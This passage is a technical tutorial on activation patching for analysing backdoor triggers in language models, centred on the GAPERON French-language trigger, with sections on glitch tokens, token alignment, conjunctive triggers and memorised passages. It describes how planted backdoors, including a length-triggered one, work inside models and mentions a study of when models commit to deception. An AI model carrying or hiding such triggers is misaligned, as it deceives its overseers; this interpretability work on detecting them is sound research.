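The GAPERON triggers are rare as sequences, but their tokens are mostly word fragments that can occur in other text, so their embeddings are probably reasonably well trained. A glitch token's embedding is poorly trained, so the input is already abnormal when it reaches the first layer. Replacing a glitch token with a common one changes both the token's identity and how well trained its embedding is.

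The form of the abnormality depends on the model. Many models use separate tables of vectors for reading and predicting tokens. Land and Bartolo explain that in these models, a token absent from a training step gets no update to its input embedding except weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights. The embedding of a token that almost never appears therefore drifts towards zero or stays near its small starting value. In models that use one table for both, every prediction adjusts every token's vector. Training pushes the vectors of tokens that are never the correct prediction in a similar direction, so they come to resemble one another.

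Suppose a researcher replaces "SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J, which has separate tables, with a common word. A component that reacts to any abnormally short embedding will differ between the runs, and so will one that responds to this particular token. Patching can't separate them with that counterfactual alone. Several others are possible:

| Counterfactual | What it keeps | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
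| A common token | Length | Identity and amount of training |
| Another glitch token | Length and, roughly, amount of training | Identity |
| The same string in smaller tokens | The text | Length and amount of training |
| The same token with a better-trained embedding | The text and length | Amount of training, and what the token means to the model |

Another glitch token is the closest counterpart to a fake trigger, and Land and Bartolo's measures can be used to match the two. They use the length of the input embedding for models with separate input and output embedding tables, and the angle between a token's vector and the average vector of known unused tokens for models with a single table. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public, these measures closely tracked how often each token had occurred, even for common tokens. A researcher could therefore choose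 replacements ranging from barely trained to well trained and see which components respond to the amount of training.

Pairing two glitch tokens is only useful if they cause different behavior. If the behavior under study is a failure to repeat the token, the second token may cause the same failure, leaving no difference to measure. The pairing works better for more specific errors, such as the misreading of "fortawesome", because a different glitch token would probably cause a different error.

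Splitting the string into smaller tokens keeps the text the same, but those tokens may be under-trained too, so they also need checking. Tokenizers usually build long tokens by merging shorter ones, which stay in the vocabulary even if they rarely occur alone. Land and Bartolo found that " TheNitrome", a fragment of " TheNitromeFan", is itself under-trained in models that use GPT-2's tokenizer.

The last option is to train the token's embedding further on text that contains the string, keeping every other weight fixed. In a model with separate input and output embedding tables, the two runs would then differ only in that vector. Even this can't fully separate identity from training, because a model learns what a token means through training, and a token that has had almost none has hardly any identity to preserve.

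## Replacement strings with a different number of tokens

Before copying an activation from one run to the other, the researcher has to decide which positions correspond. If both inputs have the same number of tokens, the researcher can match positions by number. If the replacement string has more or fewer tokens than the trigger, all the text after it shifts, and its position numbers no longer match. The shift also changes the distances between the text before the string and the text after it, which affect how the model attends to earlier text.

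### How many tokens a rare string takes

Most tokenizers merge only fragments that often occur together, so a common word tends to be a single token, while a rare string is split into fragments of other words. It is hard to predict from the spelling how many tokens a rare string will need. The words of the French GAPERON trigger have nine, seven and ten letters, yet Kulumba and colleagues report that each takes three tokens.

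The text around a string can change how the tokenizer splits it. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "Nocturnus" may have a different number of tokens in the middle of a sentence than at the start of a text. If another word touches the string with no space, letters from both can end up in one token. Counting the tokens of a phrase on its own is therefore unreliable. It is safer to tokenize every full prompt and check that the trigger's tokens are the same in each.

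An unfamiliar tokenization can even remove the behavior. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, 2025) gave models prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the second year should be later than the first. GPT-2 small got all of them right and Llama-3-8B got none. Llama 3's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so the model had presumably never seen a two-digit token followed by two more digits, and it produced blank space instead. A trigger could fail for the same reason if a stray space or quotation mark changed its tokens.

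### A replacement two tokens short

Suppose the context occupies positions 0 to 19, a nine-token trigger occupies 20 to 28, and the next word is at 29. If a seven-token string replaces the trigger, it occupies 20 to 26 and the next word moves to 27. The table shows how each token in the counterfactual run is paired with a token in the triggered run, assuming each following word is one token.

| Counterfactual run | Paired by position number | Paired by counting from the end |
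|---|---|---|
| 0–17: context | The same context token | The context token two places later |
| 18–19: end of the context | The same context token | Trigger tokens 1–2 |
| 20–26: replacement | Trigger tokens 1–7 | Trigger tokens 3–9 |
| 27: next word | Trigger token 8 | Next word |
| 28: second word after | Trigger token 9 | Second word after |

Pairing by position number puts the trigger's eighth token where the next word should be. The error at position 28 could be more serious, because in GAPERON the trigger's signal gathers at its last token, so this patch would place the signal on the second word after the replacement. The signal could affect later positions from there and make the model switch to French, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the second word carries the signal.

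Counting positions from the end aligns the text after the trigger but misaligns the context before it. It also overwrites the activation at position 0 with the one from position 2. Many models give the first token a lot of attention regardless of what it is, a pattern called an attention sink. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, found this pattern in three small reasoning models trained on outputs from the larger DeepSeek R1. Overwriting the activation at position 0 could therefore damage the output for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

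A quick way to catch both mistakes is to patch only the token embeddings outside the trigger. The two prompts contain the same words there, so if the output changes, the pairing is wrong.

### What deletion changes besides the trigger

Deleting the trigger moves the next word from position 29 to position 20. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so the word's starting activation changes. Patching the residual stream from position 29 into position 20 also copies information about being at position 29.

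The GAPERON models use the LLaMA architecture, which has rotary position encoding instead. Each attention head compares a query vector q at position m with a key vector k at an earlier position n, after rotating both by angles proportional to their positions:

score = (Rₘq) · (Rₙk) = q · (Rₙ₋ₘk)

Only the distance between positions matters, so shifting the whole text by nine places would change nothing. Deleting nine tokens from the middle preserves distances between words on the same side of the gap but brings words on opposite sides nine places closer. The distance between the last word of the context and the word after the trigger falls from 10 to 1. At that later word, a head that always attends to the previous token now attends to the end of the context instead of the end of the trigger.

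If the software stores keys after rotating them, a key patched into another position keeps its old rotation, and the model computes attention as if the key were still in its original position. Patching the residual stream avoids this because the model then computes the keys again and rotates them for their new position.

Deletion also leaves fewer tokens to attend to. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so the remaining tokens receive the trigger's share. If that share was w and the other attention scores stay the same, every other weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − w). The next word can attend to 30 tokens with the trigger present and 21 without it, so in a head that spreads its attention evenly, each token's share rises from 3.3% to 4.8%. With the seven-token replacement, there are 28 tokens and each share rises only to 3.6%.

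A difference in token count matters more when the model's components are closely tied to position. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) listed eight objects in eight boxes and asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct what one of the boxes contained. They looked for a separate circuit for each place in the list. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, the circuit for the first object scored 0.93 on questions about that object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Moving from first to eighth in a list is a much bigger change than shifting a word by two tokens, but the result shows that a circuit found at one place may not work at another. Researchers who vary where the trigger appears should check whether the same circuit works at each position before averaging the results.

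### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What lines up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Match total tokens and tokens per word | Every position, including word endings | Few strings qualify, and each tokenizer needs its own set |
| Replace the embeddings in place | Every position | The new sequence may be one that no text produces |
| Pad the shorter string | The text after the string | Padding is an unusual input too |
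| Patch only corresponding positions | The chosen positions | No results for other positions, and distances still differ |
| Map spans by role | Whole spans | Detail within each span |

Lasnier and colleagues matched their fake triggers in both total tokens and tokens per word. The second condition is easy to overlook, but it determines where each word ends. With three tokens per word, the trigger's words end at positions 22, 25 and 28. If a nine-token fake has words of two, three and four tokens, they end at positions 21, 24 and 28. A head that acts at the end of a word would therefore be active at different positions in the two runs.

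Other researchers keep only the pairs whose token counts happen to match. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models cope with damaged prompts, excludes from its patching experiments all prompts with deleted or added words, and any misspelled prompt with a different number of tokens from the original. That is reasonable, but a misspelling often breaks a common word into several tokens, so the remaining examples may be unusually mild. Token requirements can also rule out much of the data. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 pairs of questions, and only 103 had candidate answers that were single tokens in all three of their models.

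Replacing embeddings in place guarantees equal length, whether the new embeddings are noise or come from real tokens. If they come from shuffling the trigger's own tokens, the researcher has to give the shuffled tokens to the model directly, because writing them out as text and tokenizing it again could merge some fragments and produce a different number of tokens. The drawback is that the tokenizer might never produce the shuffled sequence, which makes it stranger than an odd phrase.

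### Padding in the reasoning models

Adding two padding tokens to the seven-token replacement moves the next word back to position 29. If the padding comes before the replacement, the last token of the replacement lines up with the last token of the trigger, whereas padding placed after it lines up with the trigger's last token instead. The researcher can also hide the padding from attention, which restores the distances between tokens if the hidden tokens still count toward position numbers. The model can then attend to two fewer tokens than in the triggered run. Leaving the padding visible restores that number but adds two tokens that the model has hardly ever seen in that part of a text.

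Zhang and colleagues needed padding because their models wrote part of the input. They wanted to know whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes first. One pair of questions was "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. The model's reasoning and answer for each question became part of the prompt for patching, and the two versions often differed in length. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, avoided this problem by choosing a model that doesn't write out its reasoning, so a fixed template would keep the runs aligned.

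They gave both versions the same closing phrases, then padded the start of the reasoning or answer segment wherever one version's was shorter. Padding each segment separately aligned the ends of both segments across the two versions, where they patched. Replacing the activation of the token in the reasoning that stated the answer closed at most about half the gap between the two runs.

They acknowledge that this padding could change the model's answer, and they discarded samples whose absolute logit difference exceeded 5 after alignment. This filter doesn't reliably catch changed answers. They define the logit difference as one answer's logit minus the other's, so a sample that padding moved from +3 to −3 would pass even though its answer had reversed, while one that stayed at +6 would be discarded. Even if they meant the change caused by the padding, a move from +2 to −2 would pass. It would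 be better to keep a pair only if both prompts still give their original answers, and to report how far the padding moved each logit difference.

### Corresponding positions and spans

The simplest way to avoid padding is to patch only between tokens that clearly correspond. In the worked example, the researcher could patch from the trigger's last token at position 28 into the replacement's last token at position 26, and from the next word at 29 into the next word at 27. This is enough to test whether the signal has reached the end of the trigger by a given layer. It can't show what the trigger's fourth token contributes, because the seven-token replacement has no obvious counterpart to it.

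*The Point of No Return* (2026), which looks for the sentence at which a model commits to deceiving, patches whole sentences. If the honest sentence is shorter than the deceptive one, the researchers add more honest text until the token counts match, then pair the tokens in order. This can support a claim about the whole sentence but not about a particular token, since the paired tokens may have nothing in common. The method would be a poor choice for a trigger because the seven-token replacement would take two tokens from the following text, and the trigger's crucial last token would be paired with an ordinary word.

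Spreading the seven replacement tokens evenly over the trigger's nine would at least align the first and last tokens of the two strings. After rounding, the replacement tokens would be paired with trigger tokens 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The skipped tokens would include token 3, the last token of the French trigger's first word.

A researcher can also treat a whole span as one position. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* to study how Gemma-2 2B learns a task from examples in its prompt, such as countries followed by their capitals. Their counterfactuals replaced the words with random ones, including rare ones such as "nothosaurus" and "linalool", but kept the number of tokens in each word or name the same. With ten examples in the prompt, circuits made of connections between these spans kept at least 90% of the full model's accuracy, so spans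 seem to have been detailed enough for that task. But treating the trigger as one span would hide how its signal moves to the last token, which is one of the main findings from patching GAPERON.

### Position-aware circuits

Haklay and colleagues turned the idea of spans into an automatic method. Most automatic methods for finding circuits score each connection between components by summing its estimated effects at all positions. Positive and negative effects can then cancel, and a connection with small effects at many positions can rank above one with a large effect at a single position.

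They measured both problems in GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary. Preventing cancellation changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when they changed only the sample of sentences. Scoring each connection by its largest effect at any position, instead of its total, changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6%. The second problem is especially likely with triggers, because a connection that reads the trigger's last token may matter at just one position in a long prompt.

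Their method scores every connection separately at each position, including the attention links between positions. To combine prompts of different lengths, it uses a dataset schema, a list of labeled spans that occur in the same order in every prompt and together cover all of it. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both fill the span "Subject". The score of a connection e between two spans is

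score(e) = (1/N) Σₓ Σ score(e′ in prompt x)

where N is the number of prompts and the inner sum covers every token-level connection e′ between the same two spans. Because the formula adds scores instead of averaging them, a long span can score higher simply by containing more tokens.

They tested the method in GPT-2 small on years and on the sentences about John and Mary. In Llama-3-8B, they used the John and Mary sentences and sentences in which gender stereotypes mislead the model about whom a pronoun refers to. They measured faithfulness mainly by how often the circuit's top prediction matched the full model's. In every case, position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignore position. For the years, position-aware circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer connections. Part of that reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores position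 has to include each of its connections at every position. But the smaller circuits still reproduced the model's predictions, so most of the extra connections were unnecessary.

The choice of spans affected the results. When Haklay and colleagues had a language model write the schema for the years, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span, and small circuits were less faithful. When they told it which tokens most influenced the studied model's output, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed schema did. The new circuits were about as faithful as those from the human schema. This suggests giving a trigger's last token its own span, and perhaps each of its words too.

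A schema's spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, so prompts that begin with the trigger need a different schema from prompts that end with it. A schema aligns different prompts but doesn't align the original and counterfactual runs within a pair, and each score depends on the difference between those runs' activations at the same position. A seven-token replacement for a nine-token trigger would therefore need another rule, such as putting the replacement's average activation at all nine positions, which would erase any differences between its tokens.

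### Changing length alone

These remedies don't reveal how much length matters in a particular model. A researcher can find out with strings that do not set off the behavior, some with nine tokens and some with seven. They should be as similar as possible, for example a seven-token phrase and the same phrase with two tokens added. With each string in the trigger's place and no patching,

length effect = average LD with nine tokens − average LD with seven tokens

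where LD is the logit difference. Any two strings also differ in content, so the averages need several strings of each length. The result is easiest to judge as a share of the gap between the triggered and counterfactual runs. If that gap is 7.9, as it was for GAPERON with common words, a length effect of 0.4 would be about 5% of it.

The next step is to patch between the nine-token and seven-token runs, using the main experiment's pairing rule. Neither run contains a working trigger, so if a component has a consistent effect, either it is responding to length or to the two extra tokens, or the pairing is wrong. These effects should also be divided by the main experiment's gap, because the gap between two harmless strings may be close to zero.

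Length alone may have little effect on GAPERON's output, since the shuffled trigger tokens made Kulumba and colleagues' prompts nine tokens longer but hardly changed the median logit difference. But the effects of length and strangeness could have canceled out. No text followed the string in those prompts, so the comparison can't show what happens to words that come after a trigger.

Length can matter far more in other models. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a planted behavior that depends on input length. A longer text triggered it, but raising all position numbers by the same amount did not, and neither did adding hidden padding.

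If the control shows a sizable effect, changing the position numbers can help explain it. The researcher keeps the seven-token string but numbers the next word 29 instead of 27. This restores that word's distance from the context, while the model still has only 28 tokens to attend to. Comparing this run with the ordinary seven-token run shows the effect of distance, and comparing it with the nine-token run shows the effect of the two extra tokens. Skipped position numbers are unusual for the model, so a small difference between the runs wouldn't mean much.

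## Triggers that need several tokens together

The nine tokens of the French GAPERON trigger switch the language only when they act together. The trigger is therefore a conjunction, like component C in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, which needs both A and B. Patching one part of a conjunction at a time gives very different results depending on the direction of patching.

In their hypothetical circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" if both words are present. Noising identifies both embeddings, the head and the neuron, because breaking any one of them breaks the circuit. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output has no effect while "Peace" is missing, and restoring "Peace" has no effect while "Nobel" is missing.

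### Nine signals multiplied together

Suppose each of the trigger's tokens contributes a signal that is 1 in the triggered run and 0 in the counterfactual run, and the output is their product:

output = s₁ × s₂ × … × s₉

The output is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it, so the total effect is 1. Restoring one signal in the counterfactual run leaves eight zeros, and the output stays at 0. Removing one signal from the triggered run introduces a zero, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Every token therefore has a removal effect of 1, and the nine effects add up to 9. Other rules give other results:

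| Rule for the output | Restoring one signal | Sum of nine restorations | Removing one signal | Sum of nine removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs all nine (product) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Needs any one | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the nine | 1/9 | 1 | 1/9 | 1 |
| Needs at least five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising is better for finding parts that the model needs jointly, because it changes one part while all the others still carry the trigger's signal, and one part of a conjunction makes a difference only under that condition. Denoising is better for finding parts that can replace one another, since an interchangeable part makes a difference only when all the others lack the signal. Researchers should report both, because a part can have an effect of 0 in one direction and 1 in the other. The effects are shares of the total only if they add up to it, as they do for the average.

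Both directions miss every token in the last row. This case is realistic for backdoors, because three of the five tokens in one trigger were often enough to activate the backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the two directions to sort a circuit's connections. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both do. They tried this in GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary, then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two connections changed the output much more than removing one for ADDER gates, but about the same amount for AND gates. Removing one OR connection had little effect, which was almost guaranteed because noising had already missed those connections. The labels are reliable only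 if the two circuits are about the same size, because an oversized noising circuit makes ADDER connections look like AND connections.

A trigger can also combine the two kinds of structure. Suppose the output needs two tokens, and two heads each carry the second token's signal:

output = s₁ × max(h₁, h₂)

Patching one head at a time identifies neither h₁ nor h₂, whether we restore heads or remove them. Restoring h₁ alone has no effect because s₁ is still 0, and removing h₁ alone has no effect because h₂ still carries the signal.

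A partial trigger solves this problem. If the counterfactual keeps the first token and changes only the second, s₁ is 1 in both runs, and restoring either head brings the output back to 1. In the nine-token product, a counterfactual that changes one token gives that token an effect of 1 in both directions. Testing all nine tokens takes nine such counterfactuals, and each must leave the model writing English. For a trigger that needs any five of its nine tokens, the counterfactual must keep exactly four.

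### Word orders that still work

Kulumba and colleagues tested how much the French trigger depends on order. They call its three words A, B and C, and kept the tokens within each word in their original order:

| Word order | Success rate in the 8B model |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A (reversed) | 69.8% |

The reordered trigger "Aurorum Magnificat Nocturnus" works almost as well as the original, and the full reversal still works more than two-thirds of the time. A reordered trigger can therefore be an invalid counterfactual, because both runs may contain a working trigger. A researcher could keep only the prompts on which the reversed trigger fails, but the backdoor may be unusually weak on those prompts.

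Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries is much safer, although the model still favored French on 12% of those prompts. Kulumba and colleagues don't report this rate for prompts with no added string, so some of the 12% may have favored French anyway. A random shuffle of nine different tokens keeps at least one word intact only about 4% of the time, so intact words can't explain most of the 12%. The prompts that still favor French need to be excluded or reshuffled before patching.

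The results suggest that the trigger works only if the tokens within each word are in order, but that the words can come in almost any order. Kulumba and colleagues propose that attention heads first combine tokens into words, then add the words together at the last position. Since addition doesn't depend on order, word order would hardly matter.

They also say that all three words must be present. Leaving out or replacing one word at a time would test this, but reordering the words can't. If two words were enough, the trigger would be closer to a threshold than a conjunction. Addition alone would let one or two words have a partial effect, so a strict conjunction needs a later step that responds only when the sum is large enough.

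### The circuit behind the French trigger

Kulumba and colleagues divide the path from the trigger to French output into three stages. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's signal at the last position of the prompt. The signal stays there through the middle layers, and the MLP in the final layer uses it to raise the logits of French tokens.

The evidence for the first stage looks like a conjunction. Restoring all nine trigger positions recovered about 100% of the French signal from layer 0 onward, while restoring the last position alone recovered very little in the earliest layers. (The exact layers are uncertain, because the noise in their counterfactual hid some of the early signal.)

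Single heads in layers 3 to 6 had low scores, and the top ten together accounted for only 20% to 25% of the recovery. Many heads may each contribute a little, or some heads may each carry one necessary part of the trigger. Denoising would give low scores in the second case too, because a head that delivered the entire signal for "Nocturnus" would recover nothing while the other two words were missing. Noising each of these heads in the triggered run would help to distinguish the two explanations, since removing an essential head would stop the switch rather than barely weaken it, as removing a minor contributor would.

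For the second stage, they noised the last position one layer at a time, and nearly all of the French signal disappeared each time. They call this position a serial bottleneck. In the earliest layers, the result may only mean that the model needs the trigger's ninth token, which is at that position. In the last layers, the result is nearly inevitable because the model predicts from that position. The results from the middle layers are more informative because they show that later heads don't rebuild the signal from the other eight tokens.

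Two further tests mostly support the bottleneck. From layer 28 onward, noising the other eight trigger positions had almost no effect. Blocking attention to the trigger's tokens only in the late layers had no effect, but the signal gradually weakened as the researchers extended the block back to layer 17. The last position may therefore still receive information from those tokens well after layer 7. All the prompts ended with the trigger, so the experiments can't show whether the signal would stay at the trigger's last token or move to later tokens if more text followed.

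Kulumba and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that distinguish French from English using the residual stream. The probes recognized ordinary French at every layer, but from about layer 17 to layer 26 they classified triggered prompts as English, even though the signal was still necessary for the switch. The researchers infer that the signal is orthogonal to the model's usual direction for French. The probes clearly fail to detect the signal, but its orthogonality is less certain because the French direction was consistent across their sentence pairs only in layers 0 to 5.

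### Percentages when neither run has the behavior

As a control, Kulumba and colleagues repeated the patching with shuffled tokens instead of the trigger, and used noise as the counterfactual instead of shuffled tokens. The model favored English in both runs, with logit differences of about −0.76 and −1.01. Because the gap between them is only 0.25, a random fluctuation of 0.1 would count as a 40% recovery, whereas it would count as less than 2% in the main experiment, where the gap was 6.4.

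The raw logit differences, reported instead of percentages, stayed flat whatever was patched. This shows that activations from shuffled tokens don't produce French, but individual heads could still be active on those tokens, because one part of a conjunction has no visible effect when the other parts are missing. Patching from the triggered run into the shuffled run would be more informative, and its gap of about 6 points is large enough to report the results as percentages.

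### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

The difference between the two directions is itself a measurement. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call it the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it:

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect
= LD triggered − LD after noising − LD after denoising + LD counterfactual

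Patching in both directions already gives all four numbers needed to compute the interaction. In the nine-token examples, each token's interaction is 1 when the output is the product, −1 when any one token is enough, and 0 when the output is the average. It is also 0 when the output needs at least five tokens, so an interaction of 0 doesn't prove that the tokens' effects are additive.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction depends on how far the change of input moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses it, and how curved the later computation is between the runs. The product shows the effect of distance if the counterfactual lowers each signal from 1 to c instead of to 0:

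| c | Total effect | Sum of nine removals | Sum of nine restorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 4.5 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

When the change is small, both sums are fairly close to the total. They move far apart as the counterfactual gets further away.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-2 small when they ranked attention heads by their effects in each direction. For the sentences about John and Mary, the two rankings correlated at 0.92 when the counterfactual swapped the names, but only at 0.51 when it replaced them with three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names was only 0.15. These results favor counterfactuals close to the trigger, although a small change in the text can still cause large differences inside the model. Changing one token may turn off the whole language switch, and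 the late layers could then differ as much as if the trigger were absent.

Nine heads help GPT-2 detect the repeated name. Noising ranked all nine among the top 26 of 144 heads, but their effects under denoising were close to zero. These heads are the closest thing in this circuit to a trigger detector because they respond to a combination of tokens, and a search for trigger detectors that used only denoising would have missed nearly all of them. The strongest name mover head showed the opposite pattern, with an effect of 2.58 under denoising but only 0.29 under noising.

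Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" because it leaves out the interaction, but they treat the interaction as evidence of what a component does and don't recommend removing it. Leaving it out is no reason to prefer the denoising effect, because every token in the product has a pure effect of zero.

When a researcher patches several components at once, every group of two or more adds an interaction. In the product, the nine removal effects sum to 9 and the total effect is 1, so the interactions must sum to −8. Each of the 36 pairs contributes −1, each of the 84 triples contributes +1, and the signs keep alternating for larger groups. Counting only single removals and pairs would give a total effect of 9 − 36 = −27, so testing pairs of tokens isn't enough to predict the total effect of a long trigger.

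Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, found a small interaction between a name mover head and an earlier head that normally feeds it. Altering the earlier head changed the name mover's effect by a median of 2.62% of the effect's typical size, and a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also met its criteria for a small change. But they fixed the name mover's output at chosen values, so their test excludes the earlier head's influence on what the name mover computes. In a trigger circuit, the tokens could combine through that influence.

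Patching one component at a time reveals little about how components interact. In 171 of 185 runs across three models, patching two components together made the interaction predicted from their connection more than ten times as visible, in mean square, as patching them one at a time.

### Causes that single patches miss

Mueller (2024) raises a more general objection in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Counterfactual tests usually count something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once, neither rock counts as a cause, because the other would have broken the bottle anyway. Neural networks contain a lot of redundancy, so removing one component at a time may miss important causes.

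Backup components cause a similar problem, because they take over only when another component fails. Removing the backup alone has no effect, and removing the main component alone understates its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so removing the main component would show only about 30% of its real effect.

Mueller recommends counting a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behavior or if injecting its activation produces the behavior. For a backdoor, this means using both noising and denoising. This approach would find interchangeable heads that each carry the whole signal, but not h₁ and h₂ in the earlier example, which also need the first token. Testing every combination of components would find h₁ and h₂, but Mueller acknowledges this is impractical in large models.

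Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated fully redundant, simultaneous causes in a large language model. The effects of several causes usually add up, so each cause has a measurable effect. The French trigger may be an exception, because ablating the heads it shares with ordinary French had almost no effect on perplexity in the two larger GAPERON models.

Mueller also suggests measuring effects on later components as well as on the output, which suits multi-token triggers well. In the small model Pythia 70M, Mueller traced the inputs to a feature that helps continue number sequences and found detectors for individual numbers and lists that were missing from the circuit traced from the output. With the GAPERON trigger, a researcher could look for an activation that represents the first word and measure that instead of the French logits. Restoring the word's three tokens should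 then have a visible effect even while the other two words are missing.

### Memorized passages

Memorized passages are harder because nobody chose their triggers. Any token in the prefix might matter, and different generated tokens might depend on different parts of it.

Stoehr and colleagues replaced each of the 50 prefix tokens in turn. Tokens near the end mattered most on average, but replacing a few distinctive ones near the beginning could also disrupt the recitation. One attention head in GPT-Neo 125M attended mostly to the rarest tokens in the prefix, so they suggested that the model may recognize a paragraph by its set of rare words. If replacing any one of those words stops the recitation, the set works like a conjunction, with every word required. If no single replacement stops it, the words may be redundant or the model may need only some of them, and telling these cases apart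 requires replacing several words at once.

Their score, the number of tokens before the first mismatch, can exaggerate the damage. In one example, the altered prefix turned "three actions in your inbox" into "03 in your inbox", and the text then continued as before. The score would be zero even though the model still recited nearly everything. Satvaty and colleagues make the related point that a passage can remain very likely even if the model doesn't produce it in a single attempt. Measuring the probability of each original token would avoid both problems.

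Stoehr and colleagues patched only at the position of the replaced token. The rest of the prefix was identical in both runs, so the results concern that one token and not the passage's whole set of cues. They also found different components through patching than through gradient analysis, which had singled out the head that attends to rare tokens.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, changed 2 to 30 tokens at once in a 32-token prefix by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping them. They scored each output from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the training text. Scores fell by 0.6 for memorized passages but by only 0.01 for other passages, which had little overlap to lose. Stoehr and colleagues, by contrast, found memorized paragraphs harder to disrupt, but they seem to have compared each output with the model's own original continuation, so scores could fall equally far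 for both kinds of passage.

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes patching one prefix position at a time. The researchers planted passages in the training data of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, then replaced the residual stream at one prefix token and layer with its value on random text. Some recited tokens changed, but others stayed the same under every patch, and fewer of the later tokens depended on the prefix. The researchers conclude that no single representation of the prefix encodes the whole passage.

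That conclusion is reasonable, but a token that survives these patches may still depend on the prefix, because several prefix tokens could carry the same cue. By then the input also includes the words already recited, which may be enough for the model to continue from. The researchers also patched in the other direction, moving activations from the model trained on the passages into a nearly identical model not trained on them. This could produce the first one or two memorized tokens, but almost never the first four.

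An altered prefix can still work as a trigger. In another experiment from *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, an unlearning method had cut GPT-Neo 125M's average recitation to 19 tokens with the original prompts. The researchers then tried about 1,000 variants of each prompt. The best variants with similar words swapped in drew out an average of 31 tokens, and the best that started or ended at a different point in the passage drew out 35.

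Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, made more closely matched pairs for the same model. They shortened each memorized context until the model's next token would depart from the passage, then added either the memorized token or the one the model predicted instead. One pair ended in "weightlifter." and "weightlifter who", and the model resumed the memorized text only after the first. Using a gradient-based method, they found a circuit with 14 connections, or 0.04% of the model's total.

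Removing recitation was much easier than restoring it. On web text from Common Crawl, noising this circuit cut the model's accuracy on memorized tokens from 90.5% to 4.5%, while denoising raised it from 5.2% to only 23.8%. A conjunction would produce this asymmetry, because recitation would stop if any necessary part were broken and return only if all of them were restored. Lasy and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the patches that stop recitation may simply promote other tokens.

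Their pairs also differ in ordinary grammar. After a full stop, a new sentence beginning with "He" is likely, whereas after "who" the sentence needs a verb. Some of the 14 connections may therefore have nothing to do with memorization. Patching between the same two endings in sentences that the model has not memorized would show how many of the connections reflect grammar alone.

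## Gradient estimates of patching effects

Exact patching needs a separate model run for every component, and each additional counterfactual requires another set of runs. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each activation changes. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda presents it as a quick way to find components worth patching exactly. Its estimates are particularly unreliable for components that detect triggers.

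### One backward pass for every component

Let L(a) be the output measure, such as the logit difference, when one component's activation is a and nothing else in the run changes directly. If the run's own activation is a_run and the patch replaces it with a_new, then

exact effect = L(a_new) − L(a_run)

Close to a_run, a smooth curve is nearly the same as its tangent, so

estimated effect = (a_new − a_run) · ∇L(a_run)

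The gradient ∇L has one entry for each number in the activation, and the dot product adds up their contributions. The gradient is computed on the run that receives the patch, which is the counterfactual run for denoising and the triggered run for noising.

One forward pass on each input gives every activation difference, and one backward pass gives every gradient. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 forward passes, and Nanda estimates the saving at 30,000-fold.

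Trigger experiments don't always need gradient estimates. The 8B GAPERON model has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so patching each head separately at the final position takes only 1,024 runs per prompt. Gradients help more with neurons, autoencoder features and connections between components, which are more numerous. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt.

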